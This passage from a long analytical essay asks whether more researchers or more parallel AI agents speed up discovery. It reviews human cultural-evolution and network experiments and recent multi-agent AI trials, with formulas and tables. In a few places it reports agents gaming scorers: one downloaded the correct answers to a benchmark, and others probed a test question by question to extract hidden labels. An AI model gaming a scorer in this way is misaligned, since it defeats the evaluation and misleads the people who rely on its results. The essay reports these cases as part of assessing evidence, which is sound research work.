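A study of one death per field measures the effect of a very small change in the number of researchers, so it is weak evidence about the value of having a thousand times as many. With such a small change, the possible values of λ are almost impossible to tell apart. Adding 1% more researchers raises the pace of progress by 1% if λ is 1 and by 0.5% if λ is 1/2. The 2019 study covered more than 34,000 subfields, yet its estimate for the change in a field's total papers after a star's death runs from a fall of about 0.6% to a rise of 11%, which is too wide a range to detect a difference of half a percentage point. For a thousandfold increase, though, the pace at λ = 1 would be about 32 times the pace at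 λ = 1/2.

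## Experiments and simulations with connected groups of people

Deaths and dismissals change the size of a research community only slightly, but anthropologists have compared societies with others hundreds of times their size. Experimenters can also set a group's size and control who sees whose work. Much of this research tests the claim that larger and better connected populations invented more early technology and forgot less of it.

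Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call such a population a "collective brain". This is the purest form of the accumulation model. On this view, innovation requires "a specific innovator no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron" (*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*). Large leaps usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas, rather than from one person working out how something works.

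### Why imperfect copying needs numbers

The idea owes much to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), which tried to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas separated Tasmania from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had also made bone tools. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were 15, and bone tools disappeared soon after.

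In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount a. But copies also vary, by an amount b, so a few learners surpass the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

b × (ln N + 0.577) − a

The population gets better at a skill if it is large enough for its luckiest learner to beat the old master, and otherwise it slowly loses the skill. Suppose a is five times b for an easy skill and eight times b for a hard one. The population then needs more than 83 learners to keep the easy skill and about 1,700 to keep the hard one. If isolation cuts it from 5,000 learners to 1,000, people will keep getting better at the easy skill while they lose the hard one.

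This is best-of-N, except that everybody starts the next round from the winner's result. Each step depends on one exceptional learner, as in the individual-insight model, but only a large population reliably produces one. The returns to population size diminish quickly. For the hard skill, raising the population from 5,000 to 5 million makes progress about seven times as fast, which corresponds to a parallel-returns exponent λ of about 0.3.

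### The dispute over toolkits

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies at about the time of European contact. They counted each society's tools and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part and a baited crab trap had 16, according to a column by the science writer Matt Ridley. Larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula (275,000 compared with about 1,100) and between five and six times as many kinds of tool (71 compared with 13).

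Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the evidence for it. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or did whatever most people did, larger populations were no more skilled. They also disputed the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make than bone points.

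Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found that population size mattered. One was Kline and Boyd's. Collard himself co-wrote the other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, in which differences in population accounted for 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts among 40 groups.

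The supporters, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model needs only some copying of the best people. If learners copy the most skilled person a tenth of the time, skills change a tenth as fast, but the population needed to keep a skill stays the same. They also argued that several of the six negative studies reused the same data and counted the people in each local group, when what matters is how many people share information. One dataset treated nine groups of Shoshone in the western United States as separate societies, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held yearly rituals together.

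The objection is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because supporters can blame any negative result on contacts that nobody measured. The positive results are also weak, because ten societies is a small sample and neither supporting study accounted for the tendency of larger societies to have more specialists. The toolkit studies therefore can't establish whether population size itself matters.

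### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters avoid the problem of unmeasured contacts by controlling what each person sees. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave people a jigsaw puzzle after showing them attempts by the previous "generation" of participants. The number of pieces solved rose over the generations when people saw three earlier attempts, but not when they saw only one.

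Maxime Derex and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2013, with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could then learn from other members of their group over 15 rounds. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to make the net. Larger groups more often kept both tools and improved them.

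Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Disagreements like this can depend on the choice of measure, because the best of 16 people will usually beat the best of two even if nobody learns from anyone else.

A paper plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* went against the hypothesis more directly. People studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation before making their own. Larger populations produced more varied planes and gave people better ones to copy, but flight distance improved over the generations only among people who saw a single plane. They improved about as much as people who worked alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several planes at once overloaded people's memory.

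The tasks themselves may explain the difference. A person can add the corner from one half-finished jigsaw to the edge from another, but a paper plane with the wing of one design and the nose of another may not fly well. Having more colleagues helps most when their results can be combined. AI agents can hold far more in working memory than people, so overload might set in much later for them.

### Groups that were only partly connected

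People can combine results only if they have reached different ones. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether too much contact between people could hinder this. They asked 144 students to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing ingredients three at a time. Of the 56 possible mixtures of the six starting ingredients, two produced a new ingredient, and each of these opened a separate line of research, A or B. Each discovery in a line allowed better remedies and led to the next discovery. The players didn't know that, after three discoveries, neither line could go further without the ingredient from the other line's third discovery.

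The students played in 24 groups of six, and each player had 72 attempts. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every attempt. In the other half, players worked in pairs for the first 36 attempts, then individuals took turns visiting other pairs for three attempts at a time.

| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completed line A | 50% | 92% |
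| Completed line B | 33% | 67% |
| Completed both | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that completed both lines went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, because good results spread at once. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. But the whole group then followed whichever line produced good results first, and going back to the start of the other line would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, fully connected groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then got stuck.

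Separation didn't always preserve variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had chosen the same line. Chance would predict this, since three pairs choosing independently between two equally attractive lines will all agree a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Ten pairs would all agree only about once in 500 times. But if each pair had a 90% chance of choosing line A, all ten would choose it 35% of the time. Copies of one AI model may share a preference like this, so separating them may achieve less than separating people.

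Unlike the First World War, this experiment also shows what separated groups can gain by exchanging results afterwards, because the gains came when the pairs made contact. However, Derex and Boyd designed the game so that a breakthrough required combining two lines, so the experiment doesn't show how often real breakthroughs do. Very small, isolated groups also invent more slowly and are more likely to lose what they know. The best arrangement is probably somewhere between isolation and full connection, as Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded in *Divide and conquer*.

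### Settling too early

Computer simulations had already suggested that too much communication could make a group perform worse. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 people working on a problem with many local peaks, meaning solutions that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. In each round, a simulated person copied the best solution among their contacts if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change. When everyone was connected to everyone else, they all soon copied the same decent solution and stopped exploring. When each person had only a few contacts, good solutions spread more slowly, so the group explored more alternatives and did better in the long run.

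Also in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect among simulated scientists who share evidence but don't copy one another's solutions. His scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, they use whichever method seems better to them, then update their estimates from their own and their contacts' results. Fully connected communities reached agreement fastest, but they were also the most likely to agree on the worse method.

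A small example shows how this can happen. An old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures 60%, but three doctors don't know this. Ann, Ben and Cara have all read about ten earlier patients, six of whom the new treatment cured, so each of them tries it on ten more. They have bad luck, and only 13 of the 30 recover. If all three share their results, each of them counts 19 cures among 40 patients, which is worse than the old treatment. Suppose instead that Ben talks to both of the others but Ann and Cara never talk to each other:

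| Doctor | Own patients cured | Estimated cure rate if all three share | Estimated cure rate if Ann and Cara don't talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 of 10 | 47.5% | 43% |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Cara | 6 of 10 | 47.5% | 53% |

When everyone shares, all three doctors go back to the old treatment. Nobody then produces more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. When Ann and Cara don't talk, Cara keeps using the new treatment. If she cures seven of her next ten patients, Ben's estimate rises to 52% and he tries it again. Ann will probably follow once she has seen enough of Ben's results.

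Zollman later suggested that something like this happened with stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists could keep a community from settling on an answer too early, because they keep testing an idea after others have dropped it. But if the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they could take far too long to agree.

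In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that Zollman's effect occurs only in hard problems, where the two methods are almost equally good, each scientist collects little data and the community is small. In easier cases, a fully connected community is almost always right and reaches the answer sooner than a less connected one. For example, the chance that bad luck makes all three doctors give up after the first round is about 5% with ten patients each, but only about 0.01% with a hundred each. Thirty doctors with ten patients each would be just as safe as three with a hundred each.

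Larger numbers can therefore solve the problem that fast communication causes, if the results are independent. A company with thousands of agents could pool so many quick, cheap tests that early bad luck would hardly matter. But even a rich company can repeat a large training run only a few times, so a few disappointing results could still end a promising line of work.

### Real people on efficient networks

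Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the simulations' prediction on people in 2012. Groups of 16 searched a virtual map for hidden oil, and each player could see the results of a few others. The researchers compared eight networks. In the more efficient ones, information needed fewer steps to reach everyone. The map had the kind of local peaks that were supposed to favour slow communication, but Mason and Watts reported that efficient networks did "unambiguously better" (quoted in *Copy or collaborate?*).

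Derex and Boyd think the map explains why their own result was different. Players could jump from any point on the map to any other, so one lucky guess could move the whole group off a poor peak. In Derex and Boyd's game, players could reach the best remedies only through a series of earlier discoveries. Most research is more like their game, which is also why serial depth matters.

Which network works better also depends on how people copy each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both results in simulations. Slow networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, and efficient networks did better when people copied what most of their contacts were doing. A single early success can spread to everyone who copies the best performer, but many people have to adopt it before it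 spreads among those who copy the majority.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports a contest in which people worked on data science problems. In every trial, groups with inefficient networks outperformed groups with efficient ones, which supports the case for slower communication. This is stronger evidence about AI research than the oil map is, because building statistical models is close to what AI researchers do.

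So larger numbers help only if people share their findings and the sharing doesn't make them all do the same thing. People need to share how they succeeded, not just that they did. In another experiment by Derex and Boyd, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who saw the full recipe for an item could easily make it, while those who saw only part of it had to guess the rest. Sharing may reduce the variety of ideas more than the variety of facts. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that in 16-person networks, dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. A company whose AI agents share a forum could therefore let them post every measurement immediately but have them withhold their explanations until several groups had worked out their own.

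## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

An experimenter can start the same AI model on the same task a hundred times, alone or in groups of any size, and every agent begins with the same ability and knowledge. Researchers who study human teams can't rerun a project with an extra member, and people choose their colleagues and projects, which biases comparisons between teams. AI agents don't make those choices, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on what the tenth or the hundredth copy of a researcher adds.

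### A hundred agents, arranged three ways

In the most thorough trial, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways to use a budget of up to 100 agents: running them independently and keeping the best result (best-of-N), putting them all in one large team, or dividing them into teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. Teammates shared a forum where they could post and read findings, but had no manager or assigned roles.

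All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. They attempted 12 tasks that reward long trial and error, such as filling the gaps in a formal mathematical proof, writing fast programs for graphics chips (GPUs) and tracing groundwater contamination to its source. Each agent had 12 hours, or six on a cybersecurity task, and a scorer graded the results. For each task, Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents and ten teams of ten agents.

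With 100 agents, the teams of ten beat the independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. With only ten agents, the average advantage was 10%. Six of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Best of 10 independent agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 independent agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof (% of gaps filled) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
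| Node classification (points) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Groundwater source (points) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| GPU program for attention (speed) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Ad placement (points) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| GPU program for decoding (speed) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

On the formal proof and the attention program, an average team of ten agents who shared their findings did better than the best of 100 independent agents, as the accumulation model predicts. Sharing barely improved results on ad placement, where ten independent agents already came within a few percent of the best score anyone reached. It didn't help with the decoding program either, because nearly every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

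Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8 to 30%, and on two tasks the single team did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Growing the team from 64 to 100 agents lowered the score every time. But teams of ten were not always ideal, since on node classification two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100.

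One reason may be that teammates copy one another. In one team of nine, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups of students got stuck in much the same way. But each 100-agent team had only one or two runs, and its forum index listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, while smaller teams saw everything, so a better forum might have helped. The figures for the best of ten teams are also uncertain because, with so few team runs, each depends on one or two unusually good ones.

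Separate teams kept some variety but never exchanged results. Ten teams of ten might do even better if they shared results halfway through, as Derex and Boyd's pairs did.

### The arithmetic of small teams

A simple formula explains most of these results. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that an attempt lands more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), and the best of N attempts typically lands where that chance is about one in N. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). A budget of B agents in teams of k pays for B/k attempts, so the expected best score is about:

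V = μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ and σ describe teams of size k. For independent agents, k is 1. For one team containing every agent, B/k is 1, so its logarithm is zero and only μ remains.

The square root overstates the gain at these sizes. It gives 3.03 for 100 attempts and 2.15 for ten, while the exact values are 2.51 and 1.54. In the node-classification task, agents wrote a program to label the points in a network. A single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. With the exact values, the predictions are:

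- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

The formula separates the two ways more agents can help. Teammates raise μ by building on one another's results, while extra teams only add more draws. If the spread stays the same, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to ten lowers the expected best result by 0.97 standard deviations (2.51 − 1.54). Teamwork on node classification raised the mean by 2.3 of the single agents' standard deviations, which more than made up for the lost attempts. With 1,000 agents, the loss from forming teams of ten would fall to 0.73 standard deviations, so the case for teams gets stronger as the number of agents grows.

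The formula picks the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It goes wrong when scores are far from normally distributed. For ad placement, it predicts that the best of 100 independent agents will score 62.0 + 17.9 × 2.51, or about 107, on a task with a maximum of 100. Their actual best was 77.3. Failed runs had inflated the standard deviation, and a large number of very bad attempts can't be used to predict how good the best ones will be.

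### Many weak agents against a few strong ones

Wang and colleagues also compared their small model with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, at equal cost. This is a modest test of whether using more agents can make up for lower ability. Ten weak agents cost about as much as one or two strong ones. Eight tasks had enough runs for a comparison, and when each side had the budget for five strong agents, the weak teams won on four of the eight tasks.

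On the formal proof, one strong agent beat one weak team. But eight weak teams could be run for the price of five strong agents, and the best of those teams filled 52.0% of the gaps, compared with 47.9% for the best strong agent. Repeating the strong agent added little because its scores varied little from run to run. On the attention program, however, a single run of GPT-5.6-sol reached a speed of 20.2, while the best of ten weak teams reached only 16.5.

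The number of tasks the weak agents won depends on how their computation is priced. Wang and colleagues charged them for their share of GPU time, and they won on four tasks. At list prices for tokens, they would have won on six. More importantly, the trial compared teams of weak agents with strong agents working alone. Teams of strong agents might have beaten both.

A repeat of the main trial with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, suggests that stronger agents don't always gain much from working in teams. Teams of DeepSeek agents beat independent ones at every budget on only three of eight tasks. The model already did well alone on the easier tasks, so teammates could add little.

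### What sharing adds

Comparing a team with the same number of independent agents comes close to a direct test of the accumulation model. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a single agent solved fewer than 1% of the games. A team of three solved 4.6%, which would take 13 independent agents, and a team of five solved 8.0%, which would take 33. From three agents to five, the solve rate grew by a slightly larger proportion than the team did.

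On one game, all 64 agents working alone failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A lone agent apparently had almost no chance, so more independent attempts would hardly have helped. Sharing made success possible because the games have several levels, and an agent that got through one level could tell the others how.

These gains came from just four of the 25 games. Almost all the others were too hard for Sonnet 4.6, with or without teammates. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, now succeeds easily on the benchmark. On most of these games, then, a more able model succeeded where a larger team did not, as the individual-insight model would predict.

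Sharing also slowed agents down at first, because teammates spent some of their early effort on coordination. Independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Over longer periods, the teams pulled ahead on tasks closer to research. Park and colleagues asked agents to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it 99.4% accurate. The human record was 2,461 bytes. After 96 hours, a team of four had got the program down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents had reached 3,160.

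*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in 30 past machine-learning competitions. In Meta's AIRA2 system, eight agents take solutions from a shared pool, improve or combine them, and return the results. After 72 hours, the system's entries ranked above 76.0% of human competitors on average. When the eight agents started every attempt from scratch, the figure fell to 65.2%, about the same as for a single agent that could build on its own earlier work (63.5%). Without the pool, the seven extra agents made the system faster but improved its results very little. However, agents without the pool lost access to their own past solutions as well as to one another's, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of sharing alone.

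### When teams get too large

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, varied the size of a different kind of team. Their agents discuss which directions look promising, divide themselves into groups and reorganise when progress stalls. They tried teams of four sizes on three tasks:

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
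| Predicting how mutations affect a coronavirus's binding to cells (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team never scored highest, and on the virus task the smallest team did. Most of these figures come from single runs. On the drug task, repeated runs with nine agents ranged from 0.830 to 0.867, so the gap between nine and 14 agents could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on the virus task, where three runs with nine agents all scored between 0.63 and 0.69, far below the 0.874 scored by two agents.

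In training the language model, nine agents did no better than two, though Gao and colleagues estimate that the nine would finish about three times as fast if all the agents could work at once. A single agent from an earlier system caught up with the nine-agent team when it had longer to experiment. But when both started from the team's best version, the team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. Extra agents seem to have made little difference until improvements became hard to find.

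Adding a manager didn't solve the coordination problem. In some teams of ten, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that gave the others work and collected their reports. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, lower than the average team without a manager (76.5). Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn of each other's findings only through the manager.

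### More agents or more time

A company with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to run many agents briefly or a few for longer. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with four parallel agents that each had a quarter of its budget. On a programming-contest problem, the best of the four scored 21% higher on average than the single agent. Splitting the budget brought no improvement when the task was to train a small language model.

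The 21% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each arrangement was run only three times and the single agent's scores varied greatly. The single agent's best run came within 5% of the parallel agents' best, so the main benefit of running four agents was protection against a bad run.

Both arrangements eventually stalled, and so did teams whose members could see one another's solutions. Agents made smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew. While speeding up a program for a simulated chip, one agent said, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration" when its program took 1,710 clock cycles. Teams using the same model later got the program below 1,100 cycles.

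These teams succeeded by restarting. Three times in each run, Tan and colleagues erased everything except the best solution so far and had four new agents continue from it. Of 36 restarts, 32 led to a new best solution in the next round. On the contest problem, a stalled team gained 9.2% after a restart but only 1.4% if it carried on. Restarting was also cheaper because the agents had less history to reread. The restarting teams did best on all four tasks, including the language-model task, where parallel agents had gained nothing.

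The fresh agents were no more capable than the old ones, so the plateau didn't come from a limit on the model's ability. They needed the accumulated result but did better without the history of how others had reached it, rather like the outsiders who moved into a field after its star scientist died. A restart also helped a single stalled agent, which gained 4.5% for $3.44, while the team gained 9.2% for $15.32. The single agent had more room to improve, though, because it started from a lower score.

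Wang and colleagues also found that extra time barely helped an agent working alone. On node classification, the average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two independent agents working six hours each would use the same 12 agent-hours, and the better of the two averaged 57.6.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. They ran one, two, four and eight agents for up to 72 hours and fitted the average percentage of human competitors beaten (P) to the number of agents (N) and the hours worked (t):

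P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 63% for one agent working for 72 hours and 68% for eight agents working for nine hours each, which is the same total. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the total agent-hours. Even in a system designed for parallel work, then, a company with 100 times the computing power should run ten times as many agents, each for ten times as long.

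The formula fits the data closely but is a poor guide to what a thousand agents would do. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which P always approaches 100% as the number of agents rises, so it cannot show a limit below 100%. Such a limit may exist, because after 72 hours eight agents had beaten 76.0% of competitors, while four agents had beaten 76.5%.

### How much faster larger teams work

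*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested far larger teams on a different kind of work, rebuilding existing programs from scratch in six hours. The agents could run the original program but couldn't read its code. They chose their own parts of the work, announced them to the others and merged their code into a shared version. On pandoc, a document converter, the version built by one agent passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Across five programs, the average pass rate rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128.

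So eight times as many agents added only four percentage points on pandoc. The agents started gradually, with the last of the 1,024 joining about an hour and three-quarters after the first. The later tests may also have been harder to pass, in which case the small rise understates how much extra work the agents did.

The time a team needs to reach a given result is easier to compare with the parallel-returns exponent λ. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, measured it with physical robots. They gave each agent its own two-armed robot and let the agents copy successful training methods from one another. Combining their results with the two software trials gives a rough set of estimates:

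| Task | Number of agents | Time to reach the same result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushing a block into position | 1 to 8 | 5 hours to 2 hours | 0.4 |
| Robot inserting pins | 1 to 8 | Over 90 minutes to 40 minutes | 0.4 |
| Rebuilding pandoc (30% of tests) | 8 to 128 | 90 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.4 |
| Machine-learning competitions (63% of competitors beaten) | 1 to 8 | 72 hours to about 4 hours, by the fitted formula | 1.4 |

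At a λ of 0.4, a thousand copies would work about 16 times as fast as one. The pandoc estimate is probably a little low, because only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the half-hour mark. Counting only those would give a λ of about 0.5. The competitions are the exception. A single agent slowed down so much that it took days to reach a level that eight agents sharing solutions reached in an afternoon. That advantage came from the first few agents, since going from four to eight added little or no measurable gain after the first day.

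The extra communication in larger teams partly explains the lower figures. In the robot trial, agents in these teams spent more time reading about one another's work and less time operating their robots. Eight agents also used far more than eight times as many tokens per minute as one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar pattern in organisations of software agents, where the amount of code grew more slowly than the number of agents and the volume of public messages grew faster.

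*Avalon-M1* also cites an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 5.5 in which teams of one to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing returns. OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But it didn't try the problem with a single agent, so its success can't show how much the number of agents mattered.

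### Scorers, ceilings and short runs

Nearly all these trials relied on a scorer to identify the best result. Park and colleagues also tried Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where the feedback doesn't reliably show which of two unfinished solutions is better. Two communicating agents did no better on these tasks than two independent ones. In the AIRA2 trial, eight agents kept improving between 24 and 72 hours when they were scored on a fixed, hidden test, but made no progress when they chose their own test data and reported their own scores.

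Running more agents also makes it more likely that one will find a flaw in the scorer, and best-of-N will then select the result that exploits it. AIRA2 beat the published record on 11 of 20 research tasks, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code and found problems with five of the 11. On one task, an agent had downloaded the correct answers and got a perfect score.

Many of the tasks have a maximum score, such as 100 points or passing every test on a fixed list. A team near the maximum can't improve much by adding agents, so some of the diminishing returns come from the tasks rather than the agents. Real research has fewer fixed limits, but it also requires someone to choose the question. In these experiments, the experimenters supplied both the question and the measure of success, so the trials barely tested research taste.

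The Agensh trial shows that a thousand agents can divide up a large job without a manager. It is much weaker evidence about how many new ideas they would have, because rebuilding a program isn't discovery. Every feature already exists, the agents can check their work against the original, and hundreds of them can work on separate features.

The trials were also short, with most lasting 12 hours or less and the longest lasting four days. In the language-model task that both Gao and Tan used, each training run took five minutes, so an agent could do 50 in a row, learning from each one, in just over four hours. If each training run took three months, the same sequence would take more than 12 years.

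## How alike the ideas of AI copies are

Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and preferences. They still give different answers, because a model picks its words partly at random and each agent sees different results as it works. How much the thousandth copy adds depends on how large these differences are.

### The cost of correlation

Suppose the quality of an attempt has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the attempts of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Each attempt's quality then has a part that all the copies share and a part of its own:

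quality = μ + σ√ρ × S + σ√(1 − ρ) × I

S and I both come from a standard normal distribution, with S drawn once for the whole group and I drawn separately for each copy. The best attempt is therefore the one with the highest I, and choosing it leaves S unchanged. As a result, the gain from best-of-N is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

For example, if attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the expected best of 100 independent attempts is about 75. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of each copy's own part is only 5, so the expected best is about 62.5, which halves the gain over the average. The copies' blind spots are in the shared part S, so running more copies will not correct them.

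| Correlation between copies | Share of the gain that remains | Independent attempts that a thousand copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 56 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 4 |

If the copies' scores had a correlation of 0.75, a developer would need about 570 copies to match ten independent attempts, and about two million to match a hundred. Trials that run identical agents on one task don't reveal this loss, because the agents' scores differ only in the part that the copies don't share.

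The correlation between AI copies' success on research ideas is unknown. Researchers have measured how often copies choose similar approaches, but this is only a rough guide because copies can carry out the same idea with different success, and different ideas can fail for the same reason.

### Nine copies on one research problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, and the agents looked for ways to train a larger model on these unreliable labels. A scorer measured the share of the performance gap that each method recovered:

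gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. They had far more working hours than the two researchers and could submit unlimited attempts to the scorer. Some abused this by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

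A comparison between two teams of agents is better evidence of what copies add. In the team that reached 0.97, each agent was given a different and deliberately vague starting direction. For example, one was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to consider giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine started without directions. Its members soon settled on similar ideas and progressed more slowly, finishing just under 0.7, almost triple the researchers' score. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

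To measure the crowding, they had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of method. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices at each step:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in a given family, and the sum runs over all the families in use. The entropy is 3.17 bits if nine agents each work in a different family, and zero if they all work in the same one. If six agents work on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other three each work in a different family, the entropy is 1.45 bits, about what 2.7 equally popular families would give.

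Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families. The directed team stayed spread out. Entropy is a coarse measure here, because two agents in the same family may be testing quite different ideas.

The agents could read one another's findings, so imitation may explain some of the crowding, but probably not all of it. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and this pool leaned heavily towards self-training too. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

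Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. However, the researchers supplied the starting directions, which took little effort to write but seem to have raised the result from just under 0.7 to 0.97 without more agents or a better model.

The high score also didn't fully carry over to other settings. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's judgements was too crude. But all nine agents had also tuned their methods to the same dataset and the same two small models, so they shared any bias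 this introduced, as would extra copies working with the same scorer.

### Repetition in generated ideas

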